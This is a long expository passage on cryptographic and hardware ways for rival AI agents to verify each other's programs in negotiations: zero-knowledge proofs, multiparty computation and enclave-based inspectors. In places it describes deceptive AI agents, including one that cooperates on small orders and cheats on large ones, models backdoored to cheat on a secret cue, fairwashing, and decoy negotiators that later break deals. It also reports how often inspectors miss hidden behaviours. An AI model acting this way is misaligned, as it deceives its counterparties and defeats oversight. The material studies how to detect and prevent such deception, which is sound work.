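PANDA's main idea is to have the owner, who has the weights, run CROWN outside the proof and to check only the results inside it. Finding good lines can take a long search, but the rival doesn't need to know how the owner found them. The owner commits to the weights, the lines and the intermediate results, then proves that they fit together. For max(0, z), the proof only has to show that the upper line meets the curve at the two ends of the range, because the curve bends upwards and so stays below the line in between.

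Some networks use smooth S-shaped curves instead. Checking a line against one of these takes four points: the two ends of the range and the two places where the curve is as steep as the line. One or both of those places may lie outside the range, where the line doesn't have to bound the curve. But the range depends on the secret weights, so revealing which points lie outside it would leak information about them. Zhong and colleagues solve this by multiplying two quantities whose signs change together. For an upper line, the proof shows that

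(u − z<sub>2</sub>) × (height of the line at z<sub>2</sub> − height of the curve at z<sub>2</sub>) ≥ 0,

where u is the upper end of the range and z<sub>2</sub> is the right-hand place with matching steepness. The lines that CROWN chooses pass this check whether z<sub>2</sub> is inside the range or beyond it, so the rival can't tell which.

### What PANDA can and can't do

The largest networks that Zhong and colleagues tested had 2.9 million parameters and recognised handwritten digits. PANDA took about 5 minutes to prove a claim about one of them and about 10 seconds to check the proof, while CROWN alone took under half a second. An earlier system, FairProof, proves a related property, fairness, for example that changing a person's race doesn't change a decision about them. It handled only about 100 parameters, because its work grows exponentially with the number of neurons. PANDA took about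 half as long as FairProof to produce a proof for FairProof's own small test network, and FairProof failed on even the smallest digit network.

That is a large advance, but 2.9 million parameters is tiny for a model today. DeepSeek-V3, a language model with public weights, has 671 billion, about 230,000 times as many. PANDA's running time also grows faster than the number of parameters. Making every layer ten times wider gives about 100 times as many parameters, but in theory PANDA takes 1,000 times as long. At that rate, a network of DeepSeek-V3's size would take about a thousand years on the single processor core used in these tests. PANDA also handles only simple feed-forward networks, which don't include the attention layers of language models.

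Each proof covers only inputs close to one that both sides have agreed on. Covering every input this way soon becomes impossible. If an invoice had ten numbers and each had to be split into ten ranges, the owner would need 10<sup>10</sup> proofs, which would take about 95,000 years at 5 minutes each. The supplier should therefore choose the input, because the owner might otherwise pick an invoice on which the agent behaves well.

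The rival also learns how many layers the network has and how large they are, although the owner could add dummy layers to disguise this. The rival can infer little about the owner's honesty from a missing proof, because CROWN fails to prove some true claims.

The PANDA code that Zhong and colleagues timed leaves out the steps that hide the weights, and they warn against using it to protect a confidential model. They estimate that adding those steps would make proving only slightly slower. PANDA also rounds the network's numbers to integers. In the tests it confirmed every claim that CROWN had proved, but nobody has shown that the rounding can never make it accept a false claim. Zhong and colleagues report that another system, Azkaban, has such a guarantee, but it is slower and produces larger proofs.

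### Proofs about language models

A supplier may care less about robustness than about whether a particular reply came from the model it agreed to deal with. A *proof of inference* shows that the committed weights, run on a given input, produce a given output. The owner can also keep part of the input secret, such as the agent's private instructions. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) presents a method for DeepSeek-V3 that splits the calculation into small pieces, proves each piece separately and merges the proofs into one of about 35 kilobytes.

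A *proof of training* would show that the owner produced the weights from stated data by a stated method. Such proofs take far longer because they have to cover every training step. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that needs about 15 minutes per step for an image-recognition network, so a run of 10,000 steps would take over 100 days to prove. Liang and colleagues prove a test score instead. The auditor chooses a scoring rule, the owner commits to the weights, and the auditor then chooses the test questions. The owner therefore can't train the model on them, and the proof stops the owner from answering them with a different model.

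This sequence would help against Turncoat, the agent that cooperated on small orders and cheated on large ones, because its owner could no longer tailor the agent to the test orders. But the result is still an average, so an agent that breaks one contract in 1,000 would score almost as well as one that breaks none.

An owner can use a *proof of limited change* to show that an updated model differs from a committed old one only within agreed limits (Shang, Yu and Chen, *Fine-Tuning Integrity*, 2026). One common way to fine-tune a model changes each table of weights so that every column of changes is a mixture of the same few columns, such as eight. To prove that a change fits this pattern, the owner turns the tables into polynomials and compares them at one random point. A false claim would pass with a probability below 2<sup>−243</sup>.

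The table gives the reported costs of these proofs.

| What the owner proves | Model | Time to prove | Time to check | What the timing leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One matrix multiplication in a reply** (Wang) | DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion parameters | 57 hours | 0.3 seconds | The rest of the model |
| **Score on chosen tests** (Liang and colleagues) | 1.1–1.5 billion parameters | 41–59 seconds | Under 0.5 seconds | All but the main operations |
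| **Score on chosen tests** (Liang and colleagues) | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds | Under 0.5 seconds | All but the main operations |
| **Limited change** (Shang and colleagues) | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 6 minutes | 0.01 seconds | Real polynomial commitments, which the prototype only simulates |

None of these times is for a complete system that an owner could use today. The 57 hours is for an input of 24 tokens. About 95% of that time was spent processing the weights, and the owner can reuse that work, so the same multiplication on a new input would take two to three hours. But the attention part of each layer alone contains eleven matrix multiplications. Wang expects graphics processors to make the method several orders of magnitude faster.

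The limited-change proofs partly solve the earlier problem that an owner free to update its agent can't easily show it has kept the agent's rule for returning cooperation. If that rule had its own block of weights, the owner could prove that the block hadn't changed, though the rest of the network might still feed it different information. A proof about weights also gives little evidence about behaviour, because an owner could train a model to cheat when given a secret cue while staying within the agreed pattern of changes. Shang and colleagues recommend testing behaviour separately.

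One of their checks also looks weaker than they report. It limits the overall size of a change by taking 40 random sums of the changes and accepting if all fall below a threshold. By the paper's formula, the threshold is about 4.4 times the permitted size, so a change 1.5 times the permitted size should fail about one time in eight. The paper reports that such changes failed in 498 of 500 trials.

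### Checking only a sample of the computation

Proofs of inference are slow because they cover every step. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that checks a random sample of steps instead. The owner runs the model and commits to the activation of every neuron. The rival picks one output neuron at random, then one of the neurons that feed into it, and so on back to the input. The owner reveals the activations and weights along that path, and the rival checks that each neuron on it has the correct value. Checking isolated neurons works less well, because two models often differ noticeably only in their later layers.

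Checking only a random path through the model reduces proving time from minutes to milliseconds but weakens the guarantee. It isn't zero-knowledge, because every check shows the rival some of the weights, and a rival that runs many checks can collect more of them. Anchuri and colleagues also tested it mainly against an owner that secretly runs a different model, such as a cheaper one, and it always caught models that behaved very differently. But they acknowledge that if the owner runs the right language model and tampers with its output, a random path would rarely reveal the cheating.

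A weak check can be enough when the two sides deal often. If each check has a 5% chance of catching a cheat, 100 checks have about a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95<sup>100</sup>) of catching it at least once. When a supplier sells one large consignment, there is only one chance to catch cheating, so the deal needs a stronger proof or a large penalty for cheating.

### Committing to a hidden price

An owner can also use these methods to bind itself to a rule it never shows. In an earlier example, a seller with no costs charged 500 because it thought a buyer's limit was equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1,000. If each unit cost the seller 200, its best price would be 600, and a buyer who saw that price and knew the seller's beliefs about buyers could work out the cost. But if the seller kept its price secret until the buyer named a figure, it could raise its price to that figure.

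Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2026), in *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure*, prove that a seller can commit to a rule without publishing it. Their protocol has three messages:

1. The seller sends a commitment to its rule and a proof that the rule is fair to the buyer in two senses. The buyer is never worse off than if it had stayed away, which economists call individual rationality. It also never gains by lying about what the goods are worth to it, which they call incentive compatibility.
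2. The buyer decides whether to take part and, if so, states what the goods are worth to it.
3. The seller announces the outcome and proves that the committed rule produces it.

Suppose the seller has sealed a price of 600. If the buyer bids 500, the seller announces no sale and proves that its price is higher than the bid, without revealing the price. If the buyer bids 700, it pays 600, and the seller can't raise the price to 699 after seeing the bid.

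Canetti and colleagues define secrecy with a hypothetical test in which the buyer sees two runs with different fair rules, in random order. The buyer must not be able to tell which rule is which with a probability noticeably above one half. A seller that announces the wrong outcome must fail the check almost every time. Like website encryption, both guarantees depend on the assumption that certain mathematical problems are too hard for anyone's computers. The result holds for any number of players, and the seller can prove other properties of its rule in the same way.

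The two sides could instead have trusted an intermediary with the price, but intermediaries can leak. Canetti and colleagues retell how the poet Goethe gave his lawyer a secret minimum price that a publisher had to meet. The lawyer told the publisher, who could then offer exactly that amount.

The protocol hides only the seller's information. The buyer has to reveal what the goods are worth to it, and the seller can use that figure in the next deal. A buyer who pays 600 learns the price and can still work out the cost from it. A sealed price of 10,000 passes both tests, so a price can count as "fair" without being generous.

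A purchasing agent could use the same approach for the rule "accept any price up to our limit", which is hard to show without exposing the limit. The owner would commit to the limit and prove, each time the agent refuses an offer, that the offer was too high. The supplier would know that the agent wasn't bluffing, but it would also learn a little more about the limit from each refusal.

### Errors in the equations

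A proof system first translates a claim into a circuit, a long list of equations and checks that the hidden numbers must satisfy. If the list is incomplete, a dishonest owner can produce a valid proof of a false claim.

For example, division appears throughout these systems because they round numbers to integers. To prove the result of dividing 17 by 10, the owner supplies a quotient q and a remainder r with

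17 = 10q + r.

The correct values are q = 1 and r = 7. The circuit also has to check that r is between 0 and 9. Without that check, the owner could supply q = 5 and r = −33, which also satisfy 17 = 10q + r, and "prove" that 17 divided by 10 is 5. With enough errors like this, an owner could "prove" that its model gave an answer it never gave.

Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits*, note that attackers have already exploited missing checks in other systems' circuits to forge transactions. A rival would get no warning of a forged proof, because it sees only that the proof passes. Developers have a strong incentive to remove checks because proving can take 10,000 times as long as running the model, and up to 48.7% of the constraints in the circuits that Xue and colleagues studied were unnecessary.

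Redundant checks are difficult to remove safely. Suppose two hidden numbers add up to 10, and the circuit checks that each is between 0 and 10. A developer can remove either check, because the other implies it, but removing both lets the owner use 1,000 and −990 and still pass. Xue and colleagues' tool removes a check only when the remaining ones still imply it, and it reduced proving time by a third on average. A rival that relies on a proof should therefore ask who has examined the circuit, as well as whether the proof passes.

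### Claims that nobody can yet write as mathematics

The owner can prove a claim only if it can be stated as an exact condition on the hidden numbers. For example, the owner could prove that the agent accepts every price from 95 to 105. Nobody has yet written such a condition for "The agent will keep the agreement", at least for a neural network that negotiates in ordinary language. The condition would have to cover every message and event that could arise during the contract, specify which responses would break the agreement, and define phrases such as "reasonable delay". Even if someone wrote it, the owner would still have to prove it for all those situations, and PANDA covers only inputs close to a given one.

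The owner may only need to prove a narrower promise, such as the earlier rule "pay within three days of delivery". That rule is an exact condition if a valid receipt counts as delivery, and a short payment program is simple enough for the owner to prove that it follows the rule for every receipt. Zhong and colleagues warn that people may read more into a certificate than it proves, and that an owner may show only its favourable certificates.

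### Proving facts about one program and acting through another

Even a perfect proof about a committed model doesn't show that this model is the one making the decisions. Anchuri and colleagues mention *fairwashing*, in which a company uses a biased model for its customers but shows auditors an unbiased one. If a rival can't detect the swap, the earlier theorem about undetectable deviations applies, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma both sides defect as if there had been no proof. The best defence is to demand a proof with each action. For example, a bank could release money only when the payment order comes with a proof that the committed program produced it from the messages the two sides exchanged. This is realistic for a short payment program but, given the figures in the table, not yet for a large language model. The bank's check also covers only the actions that pass through the bank. The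 owner could still use a second agent to pass the supplier's confidential prices to a competitor, and no proof about the first agent would reveal this.

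## Computing a joint verdict from two secret programs

To make a zero-knowledge proof about hidden numbers, an owner has to know them all. Each owner knows only its own secret program, so neither can prove that the two programs would cooperate with each other. *Secure multiparty computation* lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing each other their inputs. *Network Oblivious Transfer via Noisy Channels* (2025) traces the idea to Yao's millionaires' problem, in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without saying how much they have. A buyer and a seller face a similar problem when they want to know whether the buyer's limit is above the seller's cost.

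Secure multiparty computation also lets two programs simulate each other, as in DiGiovanni and Clifton's scheme, without giving either side a readable copy of the other's program.

### Splitting a secret into shares

Suppose two firms are considering a joint project that costs 80. Firm A would pay up to 37 and firm B up to 45, but each wants to keep its limit secret. They agree to keep only the last three digits of every result.

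Firm A sends B a random number, 512, and keeps 525, because 512 + 525 = 1,037, which ends in 037. Firm B sends A a random number, 268, and keeps 777, because 268 + 777 = 1,045, which ends in 045. These four numbers are *shares* of the two limits.

| | Firm A holds | Firm B holds | Last three digits of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shares of A's limit** | 525 | 512 | 037 |
| **Shares of B's limit** | 268 | 777 | 045 |
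| **Shares of the total** | 793 | 289 | 082 |

Each firm adds its own two shares without contacting the other. If they then exchange their sums, 793 and 289, they learn that the total is 82. Firm B can't work out A's limit from 512, because A was equally likely to send that number whatever its limit was.

With only two firms, however, each can work out the other's secret from the total, as A can by subtracting 37 from 82. The firms should therefore keep the total in shares, calculate shares of the answer to "is the total at least 80?", and combine only those. If the answer is yes, A still learns that B's limit is at least 43.

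### Why multiplication needs messages

Suppose the firms hold shares of two secret numbers, a = a<sub>1</sub> + a<sub>2</sub> and b = b<sub>1</sub> + b<sub>2</sub>, where A has the first share of each and B has the second. Their product is

ab = a<sub>1</sub>b<sub>1</sub> + a<sub>1</sub>b<sub>2</sub> + a<sub>2</sub>b<sub>1</sub> + a<sub>2</sub>b<sub>2</sub>.

Each of the two middle terms combines a number that only A has with a number that only B has, so neither firm can calculate either term alone.

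The usual solution is a *Beaver triple*, which consists of two random numbers u and v and their product w. A dealer, or a slower protocol between the firms, prepares the triple in advance and gives each firm only shares of it. The firms then reveal a − u and b − v to each other. These differences say nothing about a and b, because u and v are random. The product is

ab = w + (a − u)v + (b − v)u + (a − u)(b − v).

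Each firm can now calculate its share of the product on its own, because no term multiplies two numbers that are still secret. If a = 7, b = 6, u = 3 and v = 2, the sum is 6 + 8 + 12 + 16 = 42. Every multiplication needs a new triple, because using the same mask to hide two numbers would reveal the difference between them.

### From multiplication to whole programs

Any program with a limited number of steps can be rewritten as additions and multiplications. For example, if c is 1 when a condition holds and 0 when it doesn't, the rule "offer 500 if the condition holds, otherwise offer 300" becomes 300 + 200c. The firms have to compute both branches, because skipping one would reveal whether the condition held. Loops have to run for their maximum length for the same reason.

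If each program's move depends only on its own code and a public order, the owners can save work by running their programs separately and entering 1 for "cooperate" or 0 for "defect". The joint computation then multiplies the two numbers to get the verdict. When the programs respond to each other, the owners have to run them jointly. Two copies of Oesterheld's program at ε = 0.01 would need about 100 simulations on average, which would take ten seconds if each joint simulation took a tenth of a second.

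A neural network alternates between large sets of multiplications and simple functions such as max(0, z). Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) explain in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* that the multiplications take most of the time in ordinary use, but the simple functions take most of it under these protocols because they need several rounds of messages. Some newer systems avoid many of these rounds by having a dealer prepare a pair of keys for each function. The two sides reveal z plus a random mask, and each side uses its key to turn that sum into a share of the answer. Each key works only once, so the sides need a great many of them.

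### The cost of running a language model

The table shows the resources needed for one pass through a model, which produces one token. The first two rows come from *FuseFSS* (2026) and the others from Das and colleagues.

| System | Model size | Time | Traffic | Keys | What the time leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FuseFSS (2026)** | 124 million parameters (GPT-2) | 1.1 seconds | 0.8 GB from each side | 12 GB | Preparing and sending the keys |
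| **FuseFSS (2026)** | 8 billion | 10.6 seconds | Not reported | 160 GB | Preparing and sending the keys |
| **SIGMA (2024)** | 13 billion | 38 seconds | 19 GB | 419 GB | Preparing and sending the keys |
| **PUMA (2023), three parties** | 7 billion | 164 seconds | 2.1 GB | None | Processing the prompt |
| **BumbleBee (2025)** | 7 billion | 832 seconds | 5.6 GB | None | Nothing |

These rows don't rank the systems, because the hardware, networks and assumptions differ. Das and colleagues compared 62 systems in pairs and found that only one of the 1,891 pairs had directly comparable published results.

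Network communication is often the slowest part. *Comet* (2025) reports that two models of about 7 billion parameters took over an hour to write 16 tokens in response to a 512-token input, with communication taking more than 90% of that time. The FuseFSS measurements come from two graphics processors in one laboratory. BERT-base, a small model that classifies text, took 1.1 seconds there, but the researchers project 9.9 seconds over a long-distance connection.

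Two agents need many passes to negotiate. If they exchange 20 messages of 100 tokens each and every token takes as long as in the 8-billion-parameter row, the negotiation takes about six hours and uses 320 terabytes of keys. For a model with 405 billion parameters, Das and colleagues project between six minutes and almost a day per token. That model is 31 times the size of the largest one they had measurements for, so only the order of magnitude is reliable. The record for a model run under full protection has been 13 billion parameters since 2024, while the largest public models have more than a trillion.

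Most systems also approximate some of the network's functions. In the FuseFSS tests, accuracy changed by at most 0.6 percentage points. But in a borderline case, the verdict could still differ from what the original program would do.

### Parties that break the rules

Most of these protocols are secure only against *semi-honest* parties, which follow the protocol but try to learn what they can from the messages they receive. A *malicious* party may send anything. Of the 62 systems that Das and colleagues examined, 55 assume semi-honest parties and only four protect against malicious ones.

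Cheating in a semi-honest protocol can be easy. Suppose the verdict is 0, meaning the two programs wouldn't cooperate, and the firms hold shares of 640 and 360, which add up to 0 modulo 1,000. If firm A adds 1 to its share before the exchange, the total becomes 1,001, and firm B reads the verdict as 1. Stronger protocols give each shared number a check value, which is the number multiplied by a secret key that the firms also hold only in shares. To add 1 to its share undetected, firm A would also have to add the key to the check value, but it doesn't know the key.

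Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Private Inference Based on Helper-Assisted Malicious Security Dishonest Majority MPC*, call the semi-honest and honest-majority assumptions "overly idealistic". Two rivals need a protocol that protects them without an honest majority, because if one cheats, only half the parties are honest. Such protocols are slow. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SMASH*, describe a "performance collapse" when maliciously secure protocols run large models. They report a system up to 18.9 times as fast as earlier ones, but part of the speedup comes from how its traffic grows with the number of parties, an advantage that matters little with two.

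Protection takes less computation with a third party. *Mosformer* (Cheng, Xia and colleagues, 2025) reports a maliciously secure three-party system that runs BERT and GPT-2 about as fast as some leading semi-honest systems. But the rivals would have to find a third party that won't side with either of them. A dealer must also be neutral, because it knows the masks, even though it never sees the programs, and could secretly help firm A uncover B's hidden numbers.

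### Stopping after the verdict

At the end of the computation, the two sides exchange their shares of the verdict. If A receives B's share and then sends nothing, only A learns the verdict. A seller could learn this way that a buyer would accept a price of 500, then break off and open the real negotiation at that price.

Better protocols can reduce this problem but can't always remove it. Cleve proved in 1986 that two parties can't toss a perfectly fair coin by exchanging messages if one of them may cheat. Neither side knows the result at the start and both know it at the end, so at some point one side must know more than the other. Suppose A commits to a random bit, B announces one, and A then opens its commitment, with the coin counted as heads if the bits match. A knows the result before B does. If A wants heads and refuses to open whenever the result is tails, and B then tosses a coin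 instead, A gets heads 75% of the time. More rounds help, but Beimel, Omri and Orlov note in *Secure Multiparty Computation with Partial Fairness* (2010) that a protocol with r rounds can at best reduce the cheater's advantage to about 1/r.

Some functions do allow complete fairness between two parties, though when Beimel and colleagues wrote, nobody had worked out exactly which. For others, Gordon and Katz designed a partially fair protocol that works if the number of possible inputs or results is small enough, so it suits a yes-or-no verdict. Both sides receive a verdict in every round, but the verdicts are fake until a round that neither side knows. If one side stops, the other uses the last verdict it received. A cheater gains only by stopping exactly at the first real verdict. With 100 rounds, a random guess succeeds 1% of the time. If the true verdict is "yes" and half of the fake ones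 are too, stopping at the first "yes" succeeds about 2% of the time.

Complete fairness is possible when most parties are honest, so adding a neutral third party would also solve the problem. Alternatively, the two sides can remove the benefit of stopping early. For example, a bank could hold a deposit from each side and, if one side stops early, give its deposit to the other.

### False inputs

A party can also follow every step of the protocol but enter a false input. Cryptographers define security by comparison with an ideal in which a trusted party collects the inputs and does the calculation, and even there a dishonest party can submit any input. An owner could therefore enter a friendly program, get a verdict of "yes", and then run a different program.

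The joint computation can check each program against a cryptographic commitment its owner published earlier, and give no verdict if either program doesn't match. Each owner's later actions must also be checked against the same commitment. The bank, for example, pays only on proof that the committed program gave the order. If the owners instead run their programs separately and enter only "cooperate" or "defect", each also has to prove that its committed program produced that move.

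Commitments can't make an owner tell the truth about a private fact. Suppose each firm in the joint project pays the amount it enters. Firm A can save 2 by entering 35 instead of 37, because 35 + 45 still covers the cost. Firm B can also save 2 by entering 43 instead of 45. If both do this, the total is 78 and the project fails, even though the firms were willing to pay enough between them. They need a payment rule that doesn't reward understatement, or outside evidence of each firm's limit.

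### Replacing a mediator

A mediator can help players without knowing any of their secrets. In Chicken, it could toss a coin and announce which driver should hold and which should yield. Each driver would get 3 or 1 with equal probability, for an average of 2, compared with 1.5 if each independently chose at random. Neither gains by ignoring the announcement, because a driver told to yield would crash by holding, and a driver told to hold would get 2 instead of 3 by yielding.

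Dodis, Halevi and Rabin first showed that players with limited computing power can replace such a mediator with cryptography. Their protocol punishes a player who breaks the rules by keeping its payoff as low as possible, even if this also hurts the punisher. Critics called that an empty threat. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2015), in *Computational Extensive-Form Games*, give a protocol that avoids the problem. Applied to Chicken, it works like this:

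1. Driver 1 commits to a random bit.
2. Driver 2 announces a random bit.
3. Driver 1 opens its commitment. If the bits match, driver 1 holds and driver 2 yields. If they differ, driver 2 holds and driver 1 yields.
4. If driver 1 refuses to open its commitment, driver 2 holds and driver 1 yields.

Driver 1 still sees the result first, but it gets only 1 if it refuses to open, the same as if it loses the toss. Driver 2 is willing to carry out the punishment because doing so gives it 3.

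The protocol fails if driver 2 can break the commitment, because it could then choose the bit that lets it hold. Halpern and colleagues therefore assume that no feasible computation can break it. Such commitments exist if there are *one-way permutations*, functions that rearrange their inputs and are easy to calculate but too hard to reverse. Cryptographers believe that these functions exist, but nobody has proved it. The partly fair protocols of Beimel and colleagues need one-way permutations that also have a secret shortcut for reversing them.

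Halpern and colleagues' result covers only outcomes drawn at random from a game's Nash equilibria. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the only equilibrium is mutual defection, so their protocol can't produce cooperation there.

### When to use a joint computation

Joint computation is now practical for small decision modules, such as a rule for accepting a price or a small network that scores an offer. *Federated Inference* (2026) reports that small networks took under a second with two parties and several seconds with five, not counting network delay. At that scale, two owners can probably also protect against cheating and check each program against its commitment without making the computation too slow.

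For a valuable deal, the owners can get a single verdict from a model of 7 to 13 billion parameters if they can wait minutes and move hundreds of gigabytes. But the figures in the table assume semi-honest parties, which is a risky assumption for rivals with money at stake. Faster methods that shuffle a model's numbers instead of splitting them into shares are also risky, since Das and colleagues cite an attack that recovered the weights from one such defence.

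Nobody can yet run a full frontier model this way at a useful speed. Its owner can instead use a small delegate program for the joint computation, provided that the delegate makes the final decision. If the verdict has to come from the large model itself, the two sides can use trusted hardware, but they have to trust the hardware's maker. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reported that such hardware slowed models of about 7 billion parameters by only 3% to 13%.

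## Using a neutral inspector that reports only a verdict

Trusted hardware also allows a simpler arrangement than joint computation. A third program, the neutral inspector, reads both agents' programs inside a sealed environment and releases only a short answer. This addresses an objection that George Hotz, a programmer who publishes as geohot, raised after debating Eliezer Yudkowsky about the dangers of AI in 2023. Yudkowsky thought that superintelligent AIs would manage to cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. The next day, in *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky* (geohot, 2023), Hotz wrote that he couldn't see how practical agents would prove such things about each other, and that his source code was the last thing he would want to share with someone he was negotiating with.

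In the online discussion that followed, one commenter agreed that sharing code creates security risks and added that it gives each side a reason to send false code. Another replied that neither side needs to receive the other's code, because each owner can keep their main agent private, write a negotiating program that is easy to analyse, and send that program into an arena that reveals only the outcome.

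That reply addresses secrecy but not enforcement. The first commenter expected a superintelligent AI to send a negotiator that knew nothing of its real plans, get the best terms it could, and then break the deal. The second acknowledged that everyone must expect the others to respect the outcome. A working procedure therefore has to tie the verdict to what the agents do afterwards.

### The procedure

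Suppose a buyer and a seller each have a program that will carry out a contract. They could use an inspector as follows:

1. The owners agree on one question, such as "Will both programs keep the contract for every order of up to 5,000 units?", and on the allowed outputs, such as "yes" and "no".
2. They build or choose an inspector and fix its instructions. It could be a program that searches for proofs, one that runs simulations, or a language model.
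3. Each owner checks that the agreed inspector is running in the sealed environment, and only then loads its own program, in encrypted form.
4. The inspector reads both programs and runs them against each other.
5. The environment releases the verdict, along with a fingerprint of each program, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the program.
6. The environment erases both programs and the inspector's notes.

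The fingerprints help ensure that the program that acts is the one that was inspected, as cryptographic commitments do in a joint computation. A bank, for example, can refuse payment orders from any program whose fingerprint doesn't match the one that came with the verdict.

### The sealed box

In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton propose an arena without a third agent. Each agent puts a copy of itself in a shared box, where the copies can read each other's full code but can't act on the outside world. The copies work out what each side's device would disclose and do, and report only those results to the original agents. If a copy tries to send out something that the other side's device refused to disclose, the box deletes everything inside it. The box doesn't have to judge the deal, because the copies make all the strategic decisions. DiGiovanni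 and Clifton suggest that secure multiparty computation might be one way to build it.

This would help the two countries in the earlier example. Country 1's copy would see country 2's weak point immediately but couldn't report it unless country 1 had made the required commitments.

The deletion rule can itself leak information, however. Suppose country 1 instructs its copy to trigger a deletion if the weak point is in the north and to report an ordinary refusal if it is in the south. Either way there is no deal, but country 1 learns where to attack. With the earlier numbers, a war plus a successful sneak attack is worth 0.65 to country 1 and the agreement is worth 0.70, so country 1 does better without the trick if it has only one chance. If it can get a second session, it can attack first and sign the agreement afterwards. The box should therefore give the same output for a deletion as for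 a refusal, and the owners should limit the number of sessions.

### How an owner checks a sealed environment

The usual way to build a sealed environment today is a secure enclave, an area of a processor that keeps its code and data separate from everything else on the machine, including the operating system. The owner of the machine isn't meant to be able to look inside. Another party can check what is running there by *remote attestation*, which Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, describe in roughly these steps:

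1. The party that wants to check sends the enclave a new random number.
2. The enclave calculates the fingerprint of its code and signs the fingerprint and the random number with a secret key protected by the hardware.
3. The party checks the signature with the matching public key and compares the fingerprint with that of the agreed code.

The random number stops a dishonest host from replaying an old, genuine answer. The signature shows that the agreed inspector is running on a genuine chip, but it is no evidence that the inspector works well. Everyone must also trust the chip's maker, since anyone who holds the signing key can produce a valid signature for an enclave that doesn't exist.

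### Language models as go-betweens

An inspector that searches for proofs can't do much with a contract written in ordinary language. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a capable language model as the trusted third party in such cases. The parties agree on the model, the exact prompt, and limits on the inputs and outputs. The model must retain nothing between uses, and the system around it must control where information can flow.

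In one example, a regulator wants to know whether a company protects its customers' data. A model reads the company's code and database and may output only "YES" or "NO". The regulator never sees the company's secrets. A safety institute could use the same arrangement to test a laboratory's unreleased model. The institute wouldn't see the weights, and the laboratory wouldn't see the test questions, so it couldn't train its model to pass them.

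Shumailov and colleagues describe obstacles their proposal faced in January 2025. The graphics processors they discuss had no built-in way to guarantee that a model kept nothing between uses, so operators had to turn the machines off and on again. Attestation also works best when everybody can read the code and weights, which is awkward if either is proprietary. As a partial solution, the researchers suggest that a public model could read the private parts and report whether they break any of the user's conditions.

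Duddu and He then built a working version and found that an enclave alone isn't enough, because it hides the computation but doesn't stop the model from revealing secrets in its answer. In one example, Alice holds a patient's notes and Bob asks whether the symptoms are consistent with stable angina, a heart condition. A model might answer yes but also repeat or paraphrase the patient's blood test result. Duddu and He trained the model to resist attempts to extract exact wording, and added a monitor that rewrites answers in which it detects a paraphrased secret. They report negligible leakage of both kinds, even when attackers knew the defences and adapted to them, and a drop in performance of less than 6 percentage points on other tasks.

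When a one-word verdict is enough, a filter that blocks everything except "yes" and "no" is a simpler way to prevent this kind of leak. Duddu and He's approach is more useful when the owners need an explanation, for example to learn what to fix after a "no" verdict.

### Inspecting a secret and forgetting it

*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) applies enclaves to an old problem in selling ideas. Investors won't pay for an invention without seeing it, but once they have seen it, they no longer need to pay. In the paper's solution, whose name combines "NDA" (non-disclosure agreement) with "AI", the inventor's agent shows the invention to the investor's agent inside an enclave, and the two agents bargain. If both accept, the enclave releases the invention to the investor and the payment to the inventor. If either refuses, the enclave deletes the session.

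Suppose an invention is worth 100 with the investor's help and 40 without it. Without protection, the inventor keeps it secret and gets 40, while the investor gets nothing. In the enclave, the agents split the extra 60 equally, so the inventor gets 70 and the investor 30. Because the agents may make mistakes, the investor gives its agent a maximum budget, and the inventor's agent can reject a low offer. The enclave also handles enforcement well, because it carries out the exchange itself. The same design would suit two agents negotiating a contract, except that neither should receive the other's program even when they agree.

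Unlike a human negotiator, an AI agent can offer to forget an invention if the deal falls through. But the agent benefits from this only if it shares its secret in a real enclave and withholds it in a fake one. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, tested whether language models can do this. Ten models answered an investor's question about an invention, 2,000 times in all, and a judge model scored each answer from 0 (revealed nothing) to 1 (revealed everything). The models never ran in a real enclave, and the attestation result was simulated.

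| What the inventor's agent was told | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| **It isn't in an enclave** | 0.303 |
| **It is in an enclave, with no evidence** | 0.445 |
| **It is in an enclave, and attestation succeeds** | 0.468 |
| **It is in an enclave, but attestation fails** | 0.091 |

Merely claiming to use an enclave increased disclosure almost as much as successful attestation, so a rival could obtain secrets without using one. Failed attestation made all ten models more cautious, but successful attestation had mixed effects. Claude Sonnet 4.6's average rose from 0.237 to 0.640, while three models, including GPT-4o, disclosed less than they had after the claim alone.

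Bottazzi and Park also tried the idea in the board game Diplomacy, where players negotiate alliances and plan attacks in secret. They expected private negotiation to produce more alliances, but the models formed fewer and weaker ones. They suspect the models didn't recognise that their talks were protected, but they haven't confirmed this.

The owner can have ordinary software check the attestation and release the secret only if the check succeeds, so the model never has to judge whether the enclave is real.

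### How far to trust a "safe" verdict

Even a well-protected inspector makes mistakes. It may pass an untrustworthy program, which is a miss, or reject a trustworthy one, which is a false alarm. The chance that a "safe" verdict is right also depends on how many of the inspected programs are untrustworthy. If that share is u, the miss rate is m and the false-alarm rate is f, the chance is

(1 − u)(1 − f) / [(1 − u)(1 − f) + um].

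The supplier from earlier earns 20 if a buyer pays and loses 80 if it doesn't, so it needs to be more than 80% sure of payment. Suppose 400 of every 1,000 buyers' programs won't pay. An inspector with a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 5% passes 40 of those 400 and 570 of the 600 that will pay. About 93% of the 610 programs it passes will therefore pay. The supplier can ship to all 610 and earn 570 × 20 − 40 × 80 = 8,200, whereas without an inspector it would refuse everyone and earn nothing.

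A miss rate of 10% may be optimistic. In the AuditBench experiments described earlier, an AI investigator with the best available tool failed to identify a hidden behaviour 42% of the time. The table uses both miss rates, with a false alarm rate of 5% in each case.

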